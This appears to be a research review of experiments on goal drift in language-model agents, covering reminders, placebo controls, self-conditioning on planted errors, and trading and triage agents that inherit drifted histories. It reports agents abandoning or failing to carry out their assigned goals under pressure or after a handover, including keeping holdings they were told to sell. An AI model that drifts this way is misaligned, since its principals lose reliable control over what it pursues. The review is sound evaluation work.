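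Reminders restated the goal at turns 4 and 7. The figures below are averages over all turns, including those before the first reminder, so they probably understate the effect on later turns.

| Model | Divergence without → with reminders | Change | Judge's score without → with reminders | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.83 → 5.39 | −7% | 2.84 → 3.30 | +16% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 6.82 → 6.38 | −6% | 2.86 → 3.38 | +18% |
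| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.88 → 6.07 | −12% | 2.69 → 3.42 | +27% |

The judge's scores improved clearly, while divergence from GPT-4.1 fell modestly. Similarity in meaning to GPT-4.1's replies also fell slightly in two of the three models. The paper's text reports reductions in divergence of up to 30%, but these match a separate table on a much smaller scale, which lists a different Qwen model.

The comparison had no placebo, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from the goal. In some cases, divergence rose again in the turns after a reminder. The paper attributes this to loss of context or reinterpretation of the goal, but does not test either explanation.

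### Does drift settle at an equilibrium?

The equilibrium that *Drift No More?* proposes works like a spring: random disturbances push a model away from its goal, and a restoring force pulls it back. To estimate where it lies, the researchers fitted a straight line to the change in divergence from one turn to the next:

D(next) − D(now) = a + b × D(now) + noise

If b is negative, divergence tends to fall when it is high and rise when it is low. Setting the average change to zero gives the equilibrium, D* = −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B without reminders, a is 29.202 and b is −1.432, so D* is 29.202 / 1.432, or 20.4. The last column of the next table, 1 + b, shows how much of a deviation from the equilibrium carries over to the next turn.

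| Model | Reminders | a | b | D* = −a/b | 1 + b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | 1.735 | −0.957 | 1.8 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 0.742 | −1.250 | 0.6 | −0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | 15.507 | −1.049 | 14.8 | −0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | 15.818 | −1.007 | 15.7 | −0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 29.202 | −1.432 | 20.4 | −0.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 42.927 | −2.444 | 17.6 | −1.44 |

The paper describes a consistent downward shift under reminders, but the estimate for the 70B model, one of the two Llama models, rose from 14.8 to 15.7. That rise is small compared with the turn-to-turn noise, so it doesn't show that reminders did harm.

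A negative slope is also much weaker evidence of a restoring force than it looks. If someone rolls a die repeatedly, the roll after a six is usually lower and the roll after a one is usually higher, although nothing pulls the die towards 3.5. Plotting each change against the current roll gives a slope of about −1, because the next roll averages 3.5 whatever the current one is. Independent noise around any fixed mean gives the same slope, and −a/b is then that mean.

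Most of the fitted slopes (b) are close to −1. For the 70B model, 1 + b is almost zero in both conditions, so the current level of divergence barely predicts the next one. A gradual restoring force would leave part of each deviation in place from turn to turn. The other statistics also match noise. If the values were independent, the fitted line should explain half of the variation in the changes, and it explains 49.4% for both the 70B model and GPT-4.1 without reminders. The expected correlation between level and change is about −0.7, which is the figure the paper cites as support for a restoring force.

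The slope for the 8B model with reminders, b = −2.444, raises a different problem, because a linear process settles only if b lies between −2 and 0. At this slope, a deviation of 1 unit above the equilibrium becomes 1.44 below it a turn later, then 2.09 above and 3.01 below. Taken literally, the fit describes swings around the equilibrium that keep growing. The estimated fall from 20.4 to 17.6 is therefore a comparison between a stable process and an unstable one.

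These fits are based on very little data. They seem to come from a second, eight-turn task, in which a model rewrote a passage under fixed constraints while the user pressed for a more conversational style. Eight turns give seven changes between turns, and every rank correlation in the paper is a value that exactly seven data points can produce. The estimate for GPT-4.1 suggests how noisy the fits are. GPT-4.1 is the reference model, so its divergence from itself should be almost zero, and the paper reports it as below 0.05 elsewhere, but its fitted equilibrium is 1.8.

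Over conversations of about ten turns, divergence did not keep growing, and reminders lowered its average. Longer conversations may behave differently. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, models playing a student kept moving away from the role until the last of 28 messages. The paper points out that in customer-service conversations, the agent keeps bringing the goal back up by asking the customer about it, while the student's friend never mentioned the assigned persona.

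### Reminders compared with placebos

*ContextEcho* includes a placebo, which the customer-service study lacks. The main treatment, which the researchers call an anchor, is an exchange of about 78 tokens inserted after the copied session. It tells the model that it is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, then asks for a shell command on a single line and shows an example. The placebos have the same four-message structure but ask for something irrelevant, such as converting two kilometres to metres. In another arm, the researchers gave the anchor's instructions without the example, once before the session and again just before the question.

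The table shows average scores on the five questions for Claude Sonnet 5 in ten sessions, with 300 responses per arm.

| Text inserted | Score (0–3) | Gain over no insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Same instructions, given twice | 2.99 | 1.45 |
| Anchor | 2.91 | 1.37 |
| Placebo: numbered lists | 2.16 | 0.62 |
| Placebo: unit conversions | 2.00 | 0.46 |
| Placebo: headings for notes | 1.90 | 0.36 |
| None | 1.54 | – |

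The placebos produced between a quarter and nearly half of the anchor's gain. Any orderly exchange seems to partly restore the model's usual manner, perhaps by interrupting the style of the session. Without the placebos, the whole gain would have looked like an effect of the reminder.

The anchor's content added roughly another 0.9 points, but that content nearly tells the model how to answer. A model that has just read that it has no aesthetic preferences is unlikely to name a favourite language. No developer had given the model this instruction at the start of the session, so the anchor is a new instruction about the behaviour being tested, and its effect cannot show that an earlier instruction had faded.

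The effect of restating the session's goal verbatim faded, and the restatement did much worse even when the researchers repeated it every 30 messages. But the goals concerned software and the questions concerned the model's tastes, so an agent could have followed the restated goal perfectly and still scored zero. The failure shows that a reminder of one thing does little for another, and a test of the anchor's separate parts supports this. The sentence about preferences alone brought answers to the five questions close to 3, but only about 30% of replies to a request for a bare shell command met the format. The example alone raised that figure to about 95% but did not change the answers about preferences.

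A separate experiment with 20 sessions tested formats that the anchor never mentions, such as a data file with its fields in a fixed order. Copies without any insertion passed 82.1% of the time, compared with 90.2% for those with the anchor and 89.4% for those with the unit-conversion placebo, so the content of the reminder made almost no difference. Between insertion and 100 messages later, the placebo's improvement in the pass rate fell from 15 percentage points to zero, and the anchor's fell from 13 to 3. The experiment had no clean baseline, so some of the original failures may have had nothing to do with the long session.

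The result most suggestive of dilution is that a recent instruction seems to have more influence than an early one. The researchers tested four Claude models with the anchor in a recent user message and with the same identity statement in the system prompt. The recent message gave better scores on all four, by 0.15 to 0.43 points. The system-prompt version lacked the shell-command example, but on three of the models a recent statement without the example also reached the top score, so position probably accounts for most of the difference. The system-prompt version still worked fairly well, with scores between 2.50 and 2.85.

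### Whether it matters when reminders come

If goals fade, a system that detects drift and intervenes at the right moment should work better than one that intervenes on a fixed schedule. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* tested this in 1,200 conversations. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two smaller models played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. After every four messages, four models rated the student's latest behaviour on an ADHD symptom questionnaire with a maximum score of 54. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 by the end of the conversation.

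Some conversations received reminders at three fixed points, while others received one whenever the rating had moved more than about 4 points from its starting value. The rate of decline did not differ reliably between the two methods. Monitoring also didn't reduce the number of reminders, because most monitored conversations crossed the threshold often enough to receive four or five. The researchers suggest that reminders triggered by drift always come late, whereas scheduled ones can come before much drift has built up.

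The content of the reminder mattered more. Repeating the full description of the student worked somewhat better than asking the model to remember it, though the difference was no longer statistically reliable when the researchers analysed severe and moderate symptoms separately. Behaviour-specific instructions had a large advantage, but it calls for caution because another model wrote them after seeing which questionnaire item scores had changed, and the researchers then measured success with the same items. These instructions also included new information about the conversation, which the other reminders lacked.

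The researchers kept each reminder in the context for one reply, then removed it. When they repeated the full description at fixed points, ratings rose by an average of 0.8 points across the intervals that included a reminder and fell by 5.2 across those that did not. Part of that contrast reflects timing, since the steep initial decline came before any reminder. Still, the saw-tooth pattern is consistent with the model needing a recent copy of the description. Because each reminder was removed, the renewed decline cannot show how fast a reminder loses influence while it remains in the context.

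*Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to decide when to remind an agent and what to tell it. This memory agent reads the latest eight messages, keeps notes on requirements, facts and failed attempts, and may add a short reminder to the agent's next request. The reminder then disappears, like the reminders to the student. In one airline conversation, a customer claimed to have Gold status, but the booking system listed them as an ordinary member. Without reminders, the agent paid compensation based on the claim. With the memory agent, it received a reminder to rely on verified records.

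The memory agent was Claude Opus 4.6. With its help, the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 39 of 85 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench, up from 32, and its success rate in 278 customer-service conversations rose from 55.0% to 61.8%. When Opus 4.6 also did the work, the gains were much smaller, from 37 to 39 tasks and from 66.2% to 68.7% of conversations. Much of Sonnet's improvement may therefore come from the advice of a stronger model. The most direct test of this removed the notes, so Opus could comment only on recent messages. Sonnet still succeeded in 60.8% of conversations, compared with 61.2% with notes in the same set of tests.

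Letting the memory agent choose when to send a reminder brought no clear benefit here either. Requiring a reminder at every step gave a score of 61.5%, which differed from the selective result by one conversation in 278. Selective reminders did slightly better, 64.3% to 63.5%, when Wu and colleagues gave the airline, retail and telecom domains equal weight. Showing the agent all the notes at every step gave only 58.6%, so a short, relevant message worked better than a long list. Poor reminders can also do harm, as when an untrained Qwen3.5-27B served as the memory agent and a larger Qwen model scored slightly worse on another set of command-line tasks than it did alone. None of these comparisons included a placebo message.

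### What a reminder reveals about dilution

*ContextEcho* shows what a reminder, which it calls an anchor, does to a model that has not drifted. Claude Opus 4.1 talked about its preferences about as freely after filler (0.88 points) as after real work (0.93), so the session had not changed it. The anchor still raised its score to 2.77, a gain of 1.8 points. Haiku 4.5, which had drifted more than almost any other model, gained less, going from 1.40 to 2.88. The anchor evidently produces the behaviour whether or not the model has lost it.

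A reminder can also work by making clear which goal is current. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, simulated users revised their requests during the conversation. The average score was 0.59 when the user didn't restate the final request at the end and 0.72 when the user did, about the same as the 0.70 in conversations without revisions. The agent may have scored lower without the restatement only because its context held several versions of the request and it was unclear which one to follow.

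Dilution predicts that a reminder's effect will fade, since the reminder should itself lose influence as more text arrives. But the effect of the unit-conversion placebo also faded within 100 messages, and the placebo contained no goal to dilute. Fading alone therefore doesn't show whether an instruction lost influence or the effect of an interruption wore off. To tell which happened, a researcher has to track the gap between reminder and placebo over time. In *ContextEcho*, the anchor's lead over the placebo on questions about preferences was 0.83 points right after insertion and 0.99 points much later. The messages in between came from the recorded session, so the model was not merely copying its own good behaviour. At least in Claude Sonnet 5, a short, explicit instruction kept its influence despite a large amount of later text, which is hard to reconcile with dilution as a general law.

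A reminder that fails is more informative than one that works or one whose effect fades, provided that it repeats the goal just before the agent acts. If distance from the goal were the only problem, such a reminder should restore the original behaviour completely. The student simulations allow a rough check, because the final rating covered two of the student's replies, and in the fixed-schedule conversations the first came immediately after the full description. If that reply had returned to the original level of about 26 points and the other had stayed at the untreated level of about 8, the average would have been 17. The actual rating was 13.2. Judges do not score a passage by averaging its replies, so the difference is not decisive, but the description seems to have recovered only part of what was lost. The student's own recent, calmer messages may account for the rest, or the conversation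 may have moved on to subjects where the symptoms had fewer chances to appear.

A more direct test would raise the goal's influence without adding any text. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to do this that requires access to the model's internals. In every layer, the method adds a constant to the score that determines how much attention each token of an instruction receives. Over 15 tasks, it did as well as or better than prompting and other ways of steering a model. Because it adds no message, it avoids the interruption, new wording and extra example to copy that a reminder can introduce.

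The size of the boost matters. Adding a constant B multiplies an instruction's weight by e^B before the model rescales all weights to add up to one. In the earlier calculation, padding reduced a rule's share of attention from 4% to 0.8%, and a boost of 1.6 would bring it back to about 4%. If a drifted agent returned to its goal with that boost, dilution would be a good explanation. A larger boost could outweigh the agent's bad habits or other people's arguments, just as an emphatic reminder does. According to the paper, too large a boost also makes a model neglect other information it needs for the task.

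## Experiments that rewrite or transplant the agent's history

To test whether an agent's own record influences what it does next, researchers rewrite a model's past replies to make them more or less accurate, or give one model's history to another. These experiments provide the best evidence for self-conditioning. Models make more mistakes after a history full of mistakes, and several models that withstand pressure on their own continue the drift when they take over from a model that gave in. Models that reason before answering are usually less affected. But in the trading experiments, a model that inherits a history also inherits its predecessor's investments, and either could cause the drift.

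### A running sum with planted errors

Sinha and colleagues designed a task so simple that a model could fail only by carrying it out badly. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. Each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and replied with the new total. If the total was 57 and the next word had the value −64, the correct reply was −7.

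A turn counted as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong, so an old mistake did not count twice. If accuracy per turn were a constant p, the chance of making no mistakes in t turns would be p^t, which reaches one half at t = ln 0.5 / ln p. For p = 0.99, that is 69 turns. Qwen3-32B, the best model in the first experiment, was almost perfect on the first turn, but its chance of having made no mistakes fell below one half within 15 turns. That implies an average accuracy of no more than about 95.5% per turn, so its accuracy must have fallen after the first turn.

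In an ordinary run, the context grows longer and accumulates the model's errors at the same time. To separate the two effects, the researchers replaced the model's past replies with artificial ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The histories were equally long, so length could not explain differences in accuracy between them. Accuracy fell consistently as the share of errors rose, which is the evidence for self-conditioning.

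Even with a healed history, smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1. This drop may understate the effect of length, since a healed history also gives the model good examples.

The larger models Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B were still nearly perfect at turn 100 when the errors in their history were corrected, so length barely affected them. But their accuracy fell as the researchers inserted more errors into the history.

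A model that adds wrongly may still be trying to add, so bad arithmetic is not drift. Some models in the study did something closer to drift. They were instructed to think step by step before answering, but they stopped after a few turns if the history contained only their final answers. The instruction was still in the context, but the models continued the pattern of answering without reasoning. The researchers had to leave the old reasoning in the history to keep the models following the instruction.

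Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures of agents on three more realistic benchmarks, looking for agents that kept repeating a mistake. They roughly estimate that about 20% of failures on GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation) resemble self-conditioning. However, an agent may also repeat a mistake because it doesn't know what else to try, and nobody altered these histories to check.

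### Reasoning, self-checks and a sliding window

By contrast, the Qwen3 thinking models had about the same accuracy at turn 100 whatever the share of planted errors, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Thinking models are trained to reason at length before they answer. Sinha and colleagues suggest that rewarding success in training may weaken a model's tendency to produce the most likely continuation. Alternatively, they suggest, the model may approach each turn afresh because the harness removes its old reasoning from the context.

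Merely prompting a model to reason did not have this effect. Gemma3 models still self-conditioned when the history included a worked calculation for every turn. But these models were trained differently from the thinking models and also kept the old reasoning, so the comparison does not show which difference matters.

The researchers then told models to check their previous total, and recalculate it if necessary, before processing each new word. This helped Gemma3 in the early turns, but the checks took up so much text that the models ran out of context sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check. This instruction is a kind of reminder, since the model is told to correct the pattern while the pattern stays in its context.

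A sliding window instead removes the pattern by showing the model only its most recent turns. In tests on Gemma3 12B, accuracy improved as the window got smaller. A smaller window also shortens the context, so this result does not show that fewer visible errors caused the improvement.

The window works here because the task has the Markov property, meaning that the present state contains everything from the past that matters for the next step. The model needs only the last total, the new word and the dictionary. Most agents' work lacks this property. A coding agent's next step may depend on the user having ruled out a certain library at step 5, or on a fix the agent tried at step 30 that failed. At step 80, a 20-step window would include neither fact.

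### Which part of the task fails

A single score for keeping a running total can't show which ability is failing. Models in the original study could look up numbers, or add two of them, almost perfectly over long stretches, but they got worse at keeping a running total. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) scored the parts of a task separately within the same run. Qwen3-8B, a small model, processed 400 ledger entries, one per message, with its thinking mode off. Each reply had to include the number of entries so far, the entry's code in capitals and the sum of two numbers. If the code had already appeared, the model had to report a duplicate instead.

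In 20 runs, the model never miscounted the entries, and its error rate on codes and sums changed little. But its risk of a first mistake about duplicates rose from 0.19% per entry in the first half of the run to 1.1% in the second. This was partly because the later entries were harder, since only they could repeat a code from 150 or 300 entries earlier. The model also mistook new codes for old ones once in the first half of the runs and 39 times in the second.

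Self-conditioning does not seem to explain all of this. When Serval counted only steps with no earlier mistake of any kind, the error rate still rose, from 3 in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385. Eight errors are too few for a firm conclusion.

Serval also planted an error, increasing one of the model's counts by 10 after about 100 entries. In all 20 runs, the count was still 10 too high 16 to 20 entries later. The model had been instructed to add one to its previous count, and it did so correctly from the wrong number. Sinha and colleagues would have scored each later step as correct. An agent can therefore carry a mistake forward without self-conditioning, in which past mistakes make new ones more likely.

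The model also miscounted in all 20 runs when Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before every entry. Any effect on codes and sums was too small to detect. A second test, with 200 entries per run, added various messages to that block.

| Message added to the irrelevant block | Runs with a wrong count | Replies with a wrong count |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 37% |
| Neutral text before each entry | 19 of 20 | 43% |
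| Correct count before each entry | 0 of 20 | 0% |
| Correct count once, after the first error | 15 of 20 | 21% |

The single correction often failed. In five of the 15 runs that received it, the model continued from its own wrong number, and in four others it recovered for a while before going wrong again. A reminder that appears once becomes a smaller share of the history as the history grows. These reminders also gave the model the answer, which a restated goal does not. Repeating the rules of the task before each entry seemed to do harm. All eight runs with repeated rules on one computer had a mistake about duplicates within 25 entries, while runs without them had none that early.

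### A trading agent that has to change course

Arike and colleagues studied whether an agent's history can influence which goal it pursues. In their trading simulation, each step is a quarter of a year. The agent reads news and forecasts, looks up companies' emissions, and buys or sells shares. The fast-growing companies are all heavy polluters, so the agent can't maximize profits and minimize emissions at once.

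The drift score described earlier measures how the agent spends its available money, and a second score measures its failure to sell. If a baseline agent with a low-emission goal ends with 10% of its portfolio in polluting companies and the tested agent ends with 60%, the second score is 0.5.

Both scores are set to zero when a run does better than its baseline. Suppose chance puts one run 0.1 below its baseline and another 0.1 above. Their scores are 0.1 and 0, which average 0.05, even though the two runs together show no drift. Small positive scores are therefore weak evidence of drift.

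The researchers tested four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. With a simple goal prompt and 30 quarters of pressure, the models drifted in both directions. Drift scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and the pressure favoured profit, and from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and the pressure favoured low emissions. So the agents did not drift only towards goals they already favoured. The larger drift towards low emissions might reflect a preference for the environment. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the tested models, wrote the pressure messages, and those favouring low emissions may have been more persuasive.

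A harder version required the agent to change course. Its system prompt set a goal of low emissions but told it to maximize profits until the fund managed $5 billion, then switch immediately. The agent had to check the fund's size itself, and continuing to put profits first after that point counted as drift. By the time of the switch, its history contained between 2 and 64 quarters of profit-seeking, all in line with its instructions, and more than 95% of its portfolio was in profitable polluters.

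Three of the four models drifted substantially in this test, and they drifted more after a longer first phase. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never put new money into the wrong companies in 240 runs, although it sometimes failed to sell all the old shares. The other models also did worse at selling than at buying.

At the end of each run, the researchers asked the agent to state the goal it was "generally following". The answers largely matched the behaviour. Sonnet always gave the right goal, while GPT-4o mini, after both pressure and a switch, gave a wrong or mixed one in a large majority of runs. These answers are weaker evidence of a changed goal than they seem, because the question invites the agent to describe its recent conduct, which is in its context. In two transcripts, the models had not lost their instructions. Claude 3.5 Haiku recounted both phases of its instructions correctly, then added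 that it was now in "pure performance maximization mode". In the other transcript, stating the goal prompted GPT-4o to recommend selling its most polluting shares.

### Filler, noise and swapped histories

Arike and colleagues tried three replacements for the profit-seeking phase to find out what in the history caused the drift. In the ten quarters that followed, they kept up the pressure to pursue profits.

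The first substitute for the real history was a single user message of the same length that repeated one token. Apart from Haiku's failure to sell, drift was much lower than with the real history and grew little with length. This is evidence against dilution, as are the padding controls for rule-following. It does not show which feature of the real history caused the drift, because the filler replaced all of it, including the agent's trades and reasoning.

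In the second test, the researchers kept the user's messages but replaced all the agent's replies and tool calls with a sentence of random characters. Drift rose with the number of these random replies. They see this as support for pattern-matching, which is essentially their term for self-conditioning.

An agent that copies random characters can't call a tool, so it makes no trades and receives the maximum drift score. An agent that deliberately bought polluters would also score very high, so a high score doesn't show whether an agent has copied a format or pursued another goal. A history of valid purchases chosen at random would be a better test, because an agent could imitate its format and still trade towards either goal.

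The statistics are also weak. The researchers checked whether the models that drifted more with their real histories also drifted more after noise, using five history lengths per model. With five points, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant. Only one of the six correlations they could calculate was that high, and they call the result suggestive.

For the third test, they swapped histories between GPT-4o mini, which had drifted most, and Sonnet, which had drifted least. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued from Sonnet's first phase than from its own. When Sonnet continued from GPT-4o mini's first phase, it put some new money into the wrong companies for the first time. Most of these differences were not statistically significant, and a large gap remained between the two models whichever history they read. Each model also had only one recorded first phase,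 which all 20 runs at a given length shared. The researchers suspect that Sonnet's history helped because it repeatedly mentioned the final goal, but some accident in that one recording may explain the effect instead.

### Newer models that take over a drifted run

*Inherited Goal Drift* made the swap its main experiment, using models such as GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 quarters when they ran the task from the start, under pressure to abandon profits for lower emissions. The researchers then took a 30-quarter run in which GPT-4o mini had given in to that pressure and had each of the other models continue it for ten quarters. They ran each trading condition ten times.

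Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further from the goal after taking over. The thinking versions of Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but did not fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

A model that resists pressure can still be vulnerable to a record of giving in to it. The ten runs are limited evidence of how general this finding is, because they all started from the same GPT-4o mini transcript and differed only in what happened afterwards. A new model might have found it easier or harder to depart from the behavior in another transcript. The inherited history also contained 30 quarters of critical emails and news, along with praise for the change of direction, and the pressure continued after the takeover. A new model could therefore have been responding to the arguments rather than imitating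 the actions. Separating these explanations would require a version of the same transcript that kept all the messages but replaced the off-goal trades with on-goal ones.

Ambiguity can't explain most of the inherited drift, since the clearer prompt described earlier made a large difference only for GPT-5-mini. Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted slightly more with it.

### Reversed goals and contradictory orders

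In another test, each model built its own history by pursuing profits for 15 quarters. The researchers then rewrote the system prompt to make minimizing emissions the goal, as if it had always been the goal. The context contained no other notice of the change. A run counted as a successful switch if drift from the old profit goal averaged more than 0.8 over the next ten quarters.

Models in the GPT and Gemini families switched reliably. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits. The thinking version of Sonnet usually identified the conflict, writing in one run, "I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!"

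Dilution does not easily explain this result, because 15 quarters are only half the length of the runs in which Qwen and Sonnet had kept to their original goal. The difference was that the history now contradicted the goal. The researchers could not tell whether the models overlooked the new prompt or saw it and chose to stay consistent with their earlier work. Staying consistent could make sense, since a person whose written instructions no longer matched 15 quarters of accepted work might suspect a clerical error.

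Resistance to drift might also come from a general habit of obeying the system prompt over the user. To test this, *Inherited Goal Drift* gave models a system prompt demanding profits, followed immediately by a user message demanding low emissions, with no other pressure. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in all ten runs. Qwen3-235B followed it next most often, although it had readily continued GPT-4o mini's drift. Both Gemini versions and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly obeyed the user, although they had held to their goal through 30 quarters of emails and news.

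Ranking instructions correctly and resisting drift therefore seem to be partly separate abilities. The pressure messages in the trading simulation hint at a different goal but contain no order to adopt it, so a model that gives too much weight to a user's orders can still ignore them. Inherited drift also involves no competing order, since the agent sees only an example of how the work has gone so far.

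### Inherited text and inherited state

A model that takes over a trading run receives more than a transcript. It also receives GPT-4o mini's portfolio, and the drift score in *Inherited Goal Drift* depends on what the agent holds:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (on-goal holdings − off-goal holdings) / total budget

Suppose a new model inherits $100 million in off-goal shares and receives $10 million each quarter. If it puts all the new money into on-goal shares for ten quarters but sells nothing, it will hold $100 million of each kind, ignoring price changes. Its score will be 0.5, halfway to complete drift, even though every purchase was correct.

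When models inherited a history with a 32-quarter first phase of cutting emissions, followed by ten quarters in which GPT-4o mini should have pursued profits, most of them named the right goal and put their new budget into profitable companies. But they kept the old environmental shares, and only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within ten quarters. The researchers count this as drift because the prompt explicitly told agents to sell investments that no longer served the goal. Keeping the shares is a failure to follow instructions, but it differs from adopting GPT-4o mini's goal. In a run it carried out alone from the start, Qwen3-235B called two of its holdings "severe underperformers", then kept them because it had "no explicit sell orders".

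The same researchers built a second simulation in which inherited state is easier to undo. An agent orders the queue in an emergency room. Its instructions are to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, but reports of deaths and threats of bad publicity push it to treat the sickest first. The drift score is the share of insured-uninsured pairs in which the uninsured patient is ahead. For example, two insured and two uninsured patients form four pairs. If one uninsured patient is at the front of the queue and the other is at the back, the uninsured patient is ahead in two of the four, and the score is 0.5.

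Models recovered much better here. After inheriting a run in which GPT-4o mini had been under pressure, only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably. After an inherited change of goal, only Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to recover fully. An agent can reorder the whole queue in a single response, so it doesn't have to keep much of its predecessor's work. The researchers suggest that the simpler task, the different run lengths and the models' own views on insurance may explain the better recovery, but five runs per condition are too few to distinguish these explanations.

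*New Model, Old Habits* (2026) examines the same kind of handover in agents whose model changes between work sessions. It compares how the new model reasons and acts when it inherits a history and when it produced the history itself. It also distinguishes whether the earlier work was correct from which habits the history may pass on. However, the new model also continues from the state its predecessor left, so this comparison alone can't show whether an effect comes from the text of the history or from that state.

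In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) separated the two directly, using newer models. In their first experiment, an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, by looking up the correct value for each square. The researchers froze 319 runs in which the agent had entered a wrong value. They then edited the history, left the grid as it was, and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue. The score was the share of the next few unfinished or wrong squares that were correct at the end.

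| Edit to the history | Squares right at the end |
|---|---|
| None | 50.1% |
| Neutral note added | 50.6% |
| Note added that identifies the mistake and gives the correct value | 65.8% |
| Wrong action replaced by a correct one that never took place | 43.7% |

The last edit corrects the agent's mistake in the text but not in the grid, and it did more harm than leaving the mistake visible. If models simply imitated what they read, a correct example should have helped. One possible reason is that the model treated the square as finished and never went back to it, but this would explain only part of the harm. Most of the loss occurred on other squares, and the researchers don't know why.

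The truthful note's advantage is harder to interpret because the note came as a user message and supplied the answer. A note with only the correct value produced most of the gain. 71% of the runs reached the 24-step limit, so some agents might have recovered with more steps.

These results do not contradict the running-sum experiments. A running total exists only in the text, so healing the text also repairs the total. Replacing one mistake in a long history barely changes its overall pattern, so these results are a weak test of self-conditioning. They do show that a healed history can do harm when an agent's actions have lasting effects.

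In a second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues varied both text and state. They used AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as email, and stopped an agent in each of 65 tasks just after it had changed some data. They either kept or undid the change, and either kept the app's success message or replaced it with a failure message. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then finished the tasks, with these success rates:

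| Message in the history | Change kept | Change undone |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 48.9% | 28.5% |
| Failure | 38.5% | 45.4% |

The same success message helped by 10 points when it was true and hurt by 17 when it was false. In six of eight models, a group that included Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.6, the value of a success message clearly depended on the state of the data. The evidence was borderline for GPT-5, and GPT-4o mini showed no clear effect. The failure message stated that no data had changed, while the success message was often just a confirmation, so this difference in detail may account for part of the result.

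In the running example, a researcher who deletes the coding agent's forbidden edits from the history must also restore the files in `payments`. Otherwise the agent finds three converted files there but no record of having edited them, a discrepancy that neither the drifted agent nor a fresh one faced.

A trading experiment could use the same design, giving new models a drifted or on-goal history with a drifted or on-goal portfolio. Arike and colleagues tested something close to one of these four combinations when they emptied the agent's context after the profit-seeking phase but kept its portfolio. The portfolio alone had almost no effect on drift, which suggests that the text in the context was responsible in those older models, though the test included no pressure. For newer models, the most informative combination would be GPT-4o mini's history with an on-goal portfolio. If a model then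 sold good shares to buy bad ones, the inherited investments would be unlikely to be the cause.

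## Experiments that delete the history

In experiments with conversations, deleting a model's history works far better than asking the model to ignore it. But some of these experiments were almost certain to produce this result. Deletion shortens the context and removes the model's own mistakes and everyone else's arguments all at once, so its success doesn't show which part of the history caused the problem.

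### A wrong answer, pressed and then withdrawn

Shnaidman tested whether models recover after a user pushes them towards a wrong answer. In three messages about a multiple-choice question, the user first suggests that a certain wrong option might be the answer, then is "pretty sure" of it, and then insists on it. Each message repeats the question, and the model replies with a single letter. The user then half-heartedly suggests ignoring this preference, and a final message applies the remedy and asks the question again.

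The seven open-weight models were small, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and are now old. Each answered 500 questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and 500 harder ones from MMLU-Pro. That makes 14 pairs of model and question set. Shnaidman picked a wrong option at random for each question beforehand and used the same one for every model.

The measure is the probability a model gives to the wrong option's letter, compared with the clean baseline:

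gap = p(wrong option after the remedy) − p(wrong option without any pressure)

For Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU-Pro, the average probability of the wrong option was 0.081 without pressure and 0.971 after the strongest message. When the user said to reset the conversation and ignore the earlier preference, it fell to 0.343, so the verbal reset reversed about 71% of the increase. After the reset, the wrong option was the model's first choice on 35% of questions. That is close to the average probability, so the model seems to have been nearly certain of the wrong option on about a third of the questions and to have given it little weight on the rest.

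On TruthfulQA, the same model's gap was only 0.011. Across all seven models, the average gap after a verbal reset was 0.18 on TruthfulQA and 0.43 on MMLU-Pro. Models may be less likely to return to the right answer when their initial confidence in it was lower.

### Eight remedies compared

Shnaidman counted a pair as restored if its average gap was no more than 0.025 and four other averages, including accuracy, were close to the clean baseline.

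| Remedy | What the model reads | Pairs restored, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal reset | Full history, then a request to ignore the user's preference | 2 |
| Retraction | Full history, then the user's admission of having been wrong | 2 |
| System-level reset | Full history, with a warning about the user's claims in the system prompt | 2 |
| Self-verification | Full history, then an instruction to check the answer first | 3 |
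| Neutral summary | A short note that some options came up, then the question | 11 |
| Factual reconstruction | A form with the question, the options and no user claims | 12 |
| Deletion | The question alone | 14 |
| Truncation | The question with the reset request, but no history | 14 |

These counts don't reflect the size of each gap. Qwen2.5-14B's gap of 0.037 on TruthfulQA counts as a failure, and so does Gemma-2-2B's gap of 0.734 on MMLU-Pro. The count for the verbal reset may also be one too high. By the published rule and figures, only Gemma-2-9B on TruthfulQA seems to pass, unless a gap well below zero also counts as a success. Lowering the count by one would not change the ranking.

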